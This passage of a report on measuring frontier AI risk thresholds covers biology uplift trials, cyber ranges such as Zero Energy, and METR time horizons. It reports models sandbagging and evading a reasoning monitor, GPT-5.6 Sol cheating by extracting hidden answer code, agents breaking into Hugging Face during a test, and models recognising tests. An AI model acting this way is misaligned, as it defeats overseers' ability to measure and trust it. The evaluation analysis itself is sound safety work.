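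Three runs of one project are weak evidence for ranking two models. Even if the ranking is right, it places Opus 5 below CB-2 only if Mythos 5 is also below it. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it called placing the model below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. According to an online summary, jc-aiwiki.pages.dev's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 also did better than teams of specialists in a tabletop study. This is some evidence against the claim that the model cannot stand in for a specialist, although a tabletop study leaves out the laboratory work.

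According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 threshold previously concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now concerns replacing a world-leading specialist, a change Anthropic called a clarification. The earlier wording would have made it harder for Anthropic to place Mythos 5 below the threshold.

### Trials with beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The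 other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each result came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent, and on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a higher proportion of the AI group succeeded. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore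 have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but a fivefold or tenfold increase is unlikely.

The trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect on the core tasks because the tasks proved much harder than the researchers expected. They had assumed that 18.8 percent of people would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from about 7 percent to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the difference. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models of mid-2025 were harmless.

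The result is even weaker evidence about later models. The models in the trial often produced wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues point out that newer, specialised systems make fewer such errors. The participants were also inexperienced with AI. They had four hours of training, 40 percent of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More skilled users might get more out of the same models. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, whereas a real attacker would have to find the materials and put all the steps together. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

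Similar models had a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people without it (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so even these participants were not getting the most out of the models.

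The two trials used different measures, so their results are not directly comparable, but they illustrate why an undefined threshold is a problem. If a developer defined "significant" help as at least doubling a beginner's performance, Zhang and colleagues' evidence would show that the threshold had been crossed, while Hong and colleagues' would be inconclusive. The laboratory trial deserves more weight because it tests something closer to the actual danger, but its result is much less certain.

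Amazon tried to remove some of this vagueness by defining "material" uplift before a trial began. Gupta and colleagues, several of whom work there, had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only a search engine, some had an unreleased model from the start, and some had the model only on a second day, to revise a plan they had already written. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved the model. Uplift counted as material if, on at least one measure, the model improved both new and revised plans by a statistically significant amount equal to at least 10 percent of the scale.

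In biology, the experts rated 19 percent of the work done with the model as expert-level or better, above the 10 percent mark that the researchers had set, but the model gave no material uplift over a search engine. A developer would have raised an alarm if it had tested only the quality of the model's instructions, but not if it had tested only the difference from a search engine. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts had to guess whether they would work. Their average estimates went as low as 7 percent for releasing the biological agent and 2.6 percent for causing mass casualties.

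The same trial did find material uplift for radiological weapons. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test. A trial can therefore lead to a clear decision if material uplift is defined in advance, but the decision depends on that definition, since a real improvement of 9 percent of the scale would not have counted.

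### The "zone of ambiguity"

In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its thresholds had been hard to observe in practice. When its models approached some of them, it was substantially uncertain whether they had crossed. It called this the "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as the example. The models passed most of the quick, easy tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to argue strongly that it was high. The developer in the invented example is in the same position once nearly every model passes.

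Anthropic could switch on its own safeguards without knowing whether its model was dangerous, but it had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. A company without that knowledge has a weak case for asking its competitors to slow down. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous too. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. During the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, participants got access to two new models, and the paper came out six months after the last session.

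Better studies could narrow the zone. Suppose 90 percent of dangerous models and only 10 percent of harmless ones pass a demanding trial. Of the invented 100 models, 18 dangerous ones and 8 harmless ones would pass, so a pass would raise the probability of danger from 20 percent to about 69 percent. A fail would lower it to about 3 percent. Unlike the quick test, this trial would give the developer useful evidence whether the model passed or failed. No real trial has known error rates like these, and the Frontier Model Forum considers it unclear what combination of evidence is enough to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. It recommends combining several kinds of test.

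An outside review from September 2026, the *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that this later model probably does not cross CB-2. But it objects that the finding depends largely on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, with only three on chemical weapons. It also estimates that the people in the RNA design test had between two and ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may be too low. The review recommends that Anthropic consult more experts, develop new automated tests and let an outside organisation see the unpublished evidence. Access to the evidence would probably be the quickest to arrange, since it requires no new trial.

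The trials could also produce more information in the same time. Hong and colleagues learned more from tracking how far each person got than from counting the few who finished, and a future trial could make this its main measure. Gupta and colleagues suggest having AI systems grade plans first and experts check the grades, which would make large trials cheaper to repeat. Neither change would remove the delay completely, and a developer would still need to judge how far a result for one model applies to the next.

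## Cyber and AI research thresholds: how crossings were judged

Cyber thresholds should be easier to observe than biological ones. A developer cannot test a biological weapon directly, but it can test whether a model can break into a real web browser on an isolated computer. The attack harms nobody, and an expert can check the result the same day. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are a good test of this expectation, because within seven months the company went from treating one model as dangerous, as a precaution, to declaring that another had crossed its highest cyber threshold.

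### From precaution to a finding

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* said the company was planning for each new model as though it could reach High, the lower of its two cyber levels. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber. The company did so as a precaution, as it had earlier with ChatGPT agent in biology.

The next decision concerned Astra, a general-purpose model still in development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. The announcement contained no scores. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. It introduced stricter security for work on Astra and paused any work that did not yet comply. According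 to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools. The company had separately paused some training for two weeks to secure its research systems, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test that did not involve Astra.

OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, 25 days after it first raised the possibility (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

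Astra's best score was weak evidence for this finding. ExploitBench, a public test, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It contains 41 flaws in the part of a browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100 percent, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and successfully used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

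The ability that matters for the Critical threshold is finding unknown flaws, which a model that can exploit known ones might still be unable to do. OpenAI's experts tested this ability on a widely used browser and on the core of an operating system. They gave Astra the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer itself. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours.

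OpenAI says it based its conclusion on all the evidence, but these two attacks come closest to the wording of the threshold. They still don't match it exactly, because one way for a model to reach Critical is to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", and a browser and an operating system are only two. Both are among the most carefully defended software in the world, and hospitals and power companies depend on them, so it is reasonable to expect that a model that can break them can also break many other systems. But OpenAI had to infer this, and its definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

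### What an outside company confirmed

The main outside evidence at the time came from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and devices, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

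That casts some doubt on a finding about hardened systems, though differences between the tests may explain some of it. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which stops an attacker who has taken over part of the browser from reaching the rest of the computer. Astra's attack in that test would therefore not have been enough against an ordinary installation, whereas its attack in OpenAI's own test did get through the sandbox. OpenAI's experts also let Astra work for more than a day with dozens of helpers, which may have drawn out more of its ability. Irregular's results confirm that Astra was far more capable than its predecessor, but not that it had crossed the threshold.

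### The UK's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses cyber ranges to measure whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. Cyber ranges are simulated networks built by experts. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence without human help. Anterola and colleagues use results on this range from a 2026 paper by Folkerts and colleagues. They consider these results the best public evidence on this ability, but not a direct estimate of how often real criminals would succeed.

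Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones in April 2026, in 3 of 10 runs. By May it had finished 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. GPT-5.5 had finished 2 of 10 in an earlier test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Differences of this size mean little on their own, because a model that succeeds 45 percent of the time would finish 3 or fewer runs in about a quarter of such tests and 6 or more in another quarter.

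The number of steps also means that small gains in reliability can produce large jumps in the results. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that failing one step fails the whole attack. A model that completes each step 90 percent of the time would finish the range in only about 3 percent of runs, because 0.9 to the 32nd power is about 0.03. At 96.3 percent per step it would finish 30 percent of runs, and at 98.4 percent it would finish 60 percent. Testers who count only finished attacks will therefore see almost none until a model is very reliable, and then a sudden rise. Counting completed steps gives earlier warning of that rise.

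Results also depend on the computing budget. On AISI's ranges, performance kept improving up to 100 million tokens per run, the largest budget tested. (Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes.) A tester who allows fewer tokens may record a failure for a model that would have succeeded with more.

The Last Ones had no defenders watching the network and no defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for a model. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview can attack a well-defended system. The institute limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

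AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It has automated defences, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. They expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

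Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. If AISI had stopped every run at 73 million tokens, it would probably have recorded about six successes instead of 12.

Zero Energy is still easier to attack than many real networks. A setup error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, some of the usual Windows protections were off, and there was no security team to respond. The National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

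Even so, this is the closest outsiders have come to confirming OpenAI's finding. A model can also reach Critical by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only the general goal. AISI gave the models a goal and no hints, and they formed theories about the network, tested them and built their own tools. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report, says this behaviour supports OpenAI's assessment that both models meet the Critical threshold. The support came three months after OpenAI made its decision and released the model.

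### Whether cyber crossings are easier to observe

OpenAI's system card for Astra allows a direct comparison with biology. OpenAI tested whether Astra could help novices with known biological threats by giving it four sets of questions about laboratory work. Astra scored above the mark OpenAI had chosen on three of them, but the company thinks two of the sets may have become too easy to be useful. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution and said further laboratory trials might change that conclusion.

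In one of these results, whether Astra passed the 80 percent mark depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. It scored 63 percent when refusals counted as wrong answers and 90 percent when they counted as right ones. Judging whether an attack has taken control of a browser requires no such adjustment. OpenAI could therefore reach a firm view on cyber within a month, whereas it has been treating models as High in biology as a precaution since July 2025.

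A demanding cyber test is better at confirming danger than at ruling it out, unlike the quick biology test in the earlier example. Suppose again that 20 of 100 models are over the threshold. If 60 percent of those pass, along with two of the other 80 (perhaps because someone left a protection switched off), then 12 of the 14 models that pass, or 86 percent, are over the threshold. Of the 86 that fail, eight are over it, or about 9 percent. A pass is therefore strong evidence that a model is over the threshold, but a fail is much less reassuring than in the biology example, where it left only a 2 percent probability that the model was over.

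Real failures can understate what a model can do. Astra needed 29 hours for its first success against the browser, so a test that ended after one day would have recorded a failure. A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do so on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly.

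Evaluators need to check successes too. The experts learned only afterwards that they had given Astra a weakened browser. OpenAI also had to improve the grading of another cyber test because the public version did not reliably show which flaw a model had used.

OpenAI also got little warning from the tests that the threshold was close. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had classified as High.

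| Test | Tester | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | Break 22 pieces of software, nearly all through unpublished flaws | 1 | 10 |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | Meet 226 attack goals on real software and devices | 34 | 86 |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Carry out 10 long attacks from start to finish | 27% average success | 59% average success |
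| Evasion tasks | Irregular | Get past security defences | 51% average success | 52% average success |
| Zero Energy | AISI | Take over a hardened simulated network | No successes | All 11 completed runs |

Results like these leave a developer little room for a safety margin. A model can be well short of the threshold on the hardest tests while its successor is already past it, and OpenAI discovered the problem when its staff were already using Astra.

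The evasion tasks are an exception to the general rise, and they matter because real attackers usually have to avoid the people defending a network. OpenAI could largely ignore this gap under its own definition of Critical, but an evaluator applying Google DeepMind's added-harm threshold to Astra would also have to estimate how often defenders would stop the attacks, which can't be determined from a working exploit. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government article about using these models for defence, also warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use.

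Cyber crossings are therefore easier to confirm than biological ones if the threshold concerns an ability that evaluators can test directly. They are not clearly easier to rule out or predict.

### AI research: how much of a speed-up is due to AI

Thresholds for automated AI research pose a different problem, because a developer wants to know how models are changing its own work. OpenAI addresses this by testing models on individual tasks, and it placed Astra below High in AI self-improvement. In one test, Astra had to find the causes of 41 real faults in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It found 32 of them (78 percent), which was below OpenAI's mark for High.

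These tests are quick and repeatable, but they cover only part of a researcher's job. In one, the model must speed up the training of a small language model on a single chip. OpenAI points out that success at this does not show that a model can design and run training at the scale of a frontier model. The tests also go out of date, as they do in biology. OpenAI replaced its older ones partly because models were scoring too well and partly because some questions turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions.

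Anthropic looks at the pace of research instead. In September 2026, it did not find that AI had caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. But by its own index, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months.

Both results can be true. Suppose the work Claude leads used to take 26 of every 100 hours a project needed. Even if Claude now did that work instantly, the other 74 hours would remain, and the project would go only 100 ÷ 74 = 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to eliminate half the hours. The real effect could be larger, because Claude may also speed up work that people lead, or make it worthwhile to try experiments nobody would otherwise have run. It could be smaller if the experiments still have to wait for chips. The index is a useful sign that automation is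 spreading quickly, but we can't convert it into a pace of research without knowing what holds the research up.

Measuring the pace of progress directly does not show what caused a change in it. Suppose that Alder's models improve by 10 points a year on some scale for three years and then by 20 points in the fourth. In that year Alder also hires many more researchers, buys more chips and begins to use AI for most of its programming. If the extra staff and chips alone would have brought progress to 16 points, AI multiplied the pace by 20 ÷ 16 = 1.25. If they would have brought it to only 11 points, AI multiplied it by about 1.8. Alder cannot repeat the year without AI to find out which figure is right.

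Alder could address part of this with an experiment that randomly assigns tasks to researchers with or without AI and compares how long they take. That would show how much AI speeds up a task, but researchers who finish their programming twice as fast may spend longer waiting for results. To measure the effect on research overall, Alder would need to compare whole teams over many months and deny half of them the tools that it believes make them faster.

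The 2026 judgements about Anthropic differ about as much as one would expect under these conditions. METR gave mid-July as a plausible date for the crossing, almost four months before the company declared it in November. Both dates depend on a judgement about causes that neither METR nor Anthropic can check directly.

### A threshold on the rate of progress

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the observed rate of AI progress. They chose this over an estimate of harm because automated research could worsen several kinds of harm, including a loss of control over AI systems, rather than lead to one in particular. Their procedure has three steps.

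1. Quantify AI progress, so that successive models can be placed on one scale.

2. Establish a baseline trend, which is the rate at which models have been improving on that scale.

3. Determine whether a new model breaks the trend.

Suppose a combined score from many tests has risen by 12 points a year, and individual models usually fall within 6 points of the trend line. If a model on the line scored 150, a model on the line a year later would score 162. An evaluator would not raise an alarm if the later model scored 165, because models often land 3 points above the line, but would count a score of 172, which is 10 points above it, as a break from the trend.

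If the pace of progress suddenly doubles to 24 points a year, models move away from the old trend by 12 points a year, and it takes six months before a typical model is more than 6 points above it. If the pace rises by only half, to 18 points a year, the gap grows by 6 points a year and detection takes a full year. A rule could react to smaller gaps, but it would raise more false alarms, since ordinary models sometimes land a few points above the trend.

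The first two steps also involve choices that could change the answer. A test that most models now pass cannot measure further progress, so someone has to keep adding harder tests without altering the scale. If AI was already speeding up research in the years chosen for the baseline, the trend includes part of the acceleration, so a later baseline would make the same model look less unusual.

None of the three steps requires the evaluator to show that AI caused the acceleration. This avoids the hardest part of Anthropic's test and makes it easier for outsiders to apply the rule to several companies. But a sudden increase in chips or a clever idea from a human researcher could also trigger the rule. That seems acceptable for a rule meant to start a closer examination, because very fast progress leaves less time to prepare safeguards whatever its cause. The rule is a weaker basis for requiring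 safeguards specifically against automated research.

Outsiders would also see the acceleration later than the developer, because they usually cannot test a model until the developer releases it or gives them access. Anthropic can declare an expected doubling sooner, but anyone checking that declaration has to judge a forecast about models that do not yet exist.

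## Whether a measurement holds across models and test conditions

A trend in AI progress is only as reliable as the scores it is based on. A new model can score higher than an old one because it is better, or because the test conditions changed, for instance because the testers gave the new model better tools or more time. The difference can also come from a faulty test that rejects right answers or lets a model pass without doing the task.

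Suppose Alder's June model solved 27 of the 50 waterworks tasks and its September model solves 33. Between the two tests, Alder repaired some tasks that had rejected valid attacks and switched to a better harness. Without retesting the June model, Alder would report the six extra tasks as a jump in ability. In the retest, with the repairs in place, the June model solves 29 of the 50 tasks with the old harness and 32 with the new one. The repairs therefore account for two of the six extra tasks and the harness for three, which leaves one for the new model.

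A threshold can transfer from one model to another only if testers control for test conditions and faults. Alder based its threshold of 25 on an estimate of what a dangerous model would score on Alder's test with Alder's harness. If a rival runs the same 50 tasks with a weaker harness, its model might score 20 and look safe even if it is as capable as that dangerous model.

*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) raised this problem early. It treats the first version of Anthropic's policy as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so under the policy Anthropic infers it from capability tests and red-teaming. Such an instrument needs validity (it measures what it is supposed to measure) and reliability (it gives consistent results across evaluators and contexts). Kasirzadeh doubted that the policy had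 either. Red-teaming depends on the testers' skill, users can make a model more capable after release, and several models that are each below a threshold might exceed it together. Kasirzadeh argued from the wording of the policy and had no data on the size of the errors. METR's later work makes it possible to estimate some of these errors.

### How METR computes a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines METR's best-known measure, the 50 percent time horizon, as the length of task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a human expert. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do.

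METR pays skilled people to attempt its tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or relies on an estimate if it has no reliable times. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

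Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50 percent horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6. It would succeed about 70 percent of the time on a three-hour task and 30 percent of the time on a 48-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon would be 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. A threshold in hours therefore means little without a success rate.

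Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, results on easy tasks affect the estimate for hard ones. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, but its estimated 50 percent horizon was nine hours instead of 12. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened its curve, and a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50 percent.

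A mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 had a similar effect. Its software penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. The correction cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and changed earlier models' horizons less. If a law had required safeguards for models with horizons of ten hours or more, the correction could have moved a model from 12 hours to 9.6, below the threshold, without any change in the model or its answers.

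### Too few long tasks

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) has human times for only five of those 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five tasks in the whole set take 16 hours or longer and none takes more than 30 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set.

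When a model solves most of the long tasks, METR has little evidence of where the model's ability ends. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95 percent interval around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from five hours to 66. If a threshold fell within that range, METR could not tell from the estimate whether the model had crossed it.

The estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80 percent of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for this noise might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30 percent, though METR says the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis by a forum user, found a different error that makes the horizons too short.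 METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that defeated most people can look easier than it is. Taking the failures into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The two corrections may partly cancel out.

The rate of growth is more stable than the horizons. The time horizons take to double changed by less than 10 percent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect this doubling time, but it can easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Changing the tasks can affect both the horizons and the doubling time. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributed most of the changes in the horizons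 to the new tasks and random variation between runs.

Equal multiples of the horizon can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the human time grows. It found that they hardly get harder between about two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that set its warning mark at a tenth of the dangerous horizon would have a much smaller safety margin if that horizon were 30 minutes than if it were five hours.

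### The same measure on real research

Horizons also depend on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its coding agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. By kind of task, success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. A test made up mostly of monitoring tasks would therefore give a much longer horizon than one made up mostly of writing serving code.

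In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. After adjusting in the agents' favour for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. Extrapolating from a general index of AI ability gives a task length 33 times as long.

Part of this gap arises because METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the project. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster, and the full factor of ten would reduce the gap to a factor of about 3.3. Naam's comparison also relies on an extrapolation, because METR had no reliable direct measurement of the newest models. The comparison is still a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of an experienced employee's work.

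### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The largest uncertainty in METR's record came from how to score attempts in which the model cheated. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts.

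| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval | What the figure is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Comparison with other models that METR marked the same way |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Very little, because several important long tasks have no data left |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | A sign of how often the model can satisfy an automatic check by any means |

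The first figure probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks if it had not cheated. The last figure overstates the model's ability to do research, but it is relevant to a developer that plans to check the model's work automatically. If the threshold were 40 hours, the model would be below it on METR's usual method and above it on the other two. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

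METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so the time horizon contributed little to the only threshold judgement METR made from this evaluation.

METR also thinks that the prompts in a harness and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Two equally capable models could get different horizons if one received instructions that discouraged cheating more effectively. A tester comparing them has to keep the instructions the same, as well as the tasks and the marking.

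### One model with two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can affect a score. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out how to succeed in interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September 2026 the model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness, which does not favour any developer. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model keeps available as it works.

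The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the like-for-like figure, and it is the right one for comparing Astra with competitors' models. For a decision about safeguards, 99.9 percent would be more useful, because people with access to OpenAI's features can get that performance. If a competitor's model had scored 80 percent with the Standard harness, Astra's 99.9 percent would not show that Astra was more capable under equal conditions. If a rule required safeguards at 80 percent without naming a harness, OpenAI could justify saying either that Astra had reached the threshold or that it had not.

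Changing the software does not always make such a difference. METR tested five models on its old tasks in both its previous test software and its replacement. The horizon of o3, an OpenAI model, fell from 94 minutes to 78, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only o3 and GPT-4o had significantly different success rates in the two systems, and both did better in the old one. On the new tasks the difference almost disappeared, with o3 at 116 minutes in the old software and 119 in the new. METR was replacing one general system with another, whereas OpenAI's features probably addressed a particular weakness in long interactive tasks.

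### What elicitation can add after the decision

Testers can elicit a model's ability only with the methods they have at the time. METR, for example, tries out harnesses on a small set of practice tasks before it runs the main test. After release, thousands of users may find better methods. They can connect the model to search tools or specialised software, divide a long job among several copies, or train the model further on examples of the work they want it to do. Developers can restrict further training on their own servers, but not once they have published the weights.

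More computing time improves a model's results in two ways. A user can let each attempt run longer, which kept improving results on the UK's simulated networks up to the largest computing budget AISI tried. A user can also make more attempts. If a model had a 50 percent chance of success on each attempt at every task, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts at a task would produce at least one success 99.9 percent of the time (1 − 0.5^10).

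Real attempts are less independent than this. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts help mainly with the mixed third, so they could raise the share of tasks solved at least once from about a half to about two thirds. The user also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy if the model has taken control of a computer but much harder if it has written ten different laboratory plans.

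Several small gains can together push a model past a threshold. Suppose an Alder model scores 20 when Alder decides to release it without the extra safeguards. Over the following year, better tools add four tasks to its score, further training adds five and longer runs add seven. The model now scores 36, past the 35 that Alder's experts associated with real danger, although nobody has built a new model. Alder set its safety margin of ten to absorb some of this growth, but the model passed the mark for action after its release, so Alder would find out only by retesting it.

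Records from actual use rarely separate these gains from those due to better models. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23 to 46 percent between March and October 2026. The company released new models in that period, and its researchers were probably also getting better at using them. The overall rise is useful for deciding how closely to watch AI research at OpenAI, but it does not show how much more an unchanged model could do in October than in March.

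Models may also recognise tests and behave differently in them, or perform below their ability. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, so a low score from a model that does this does not by itself rule out a dangerous ability.

### An audit of a faulty test

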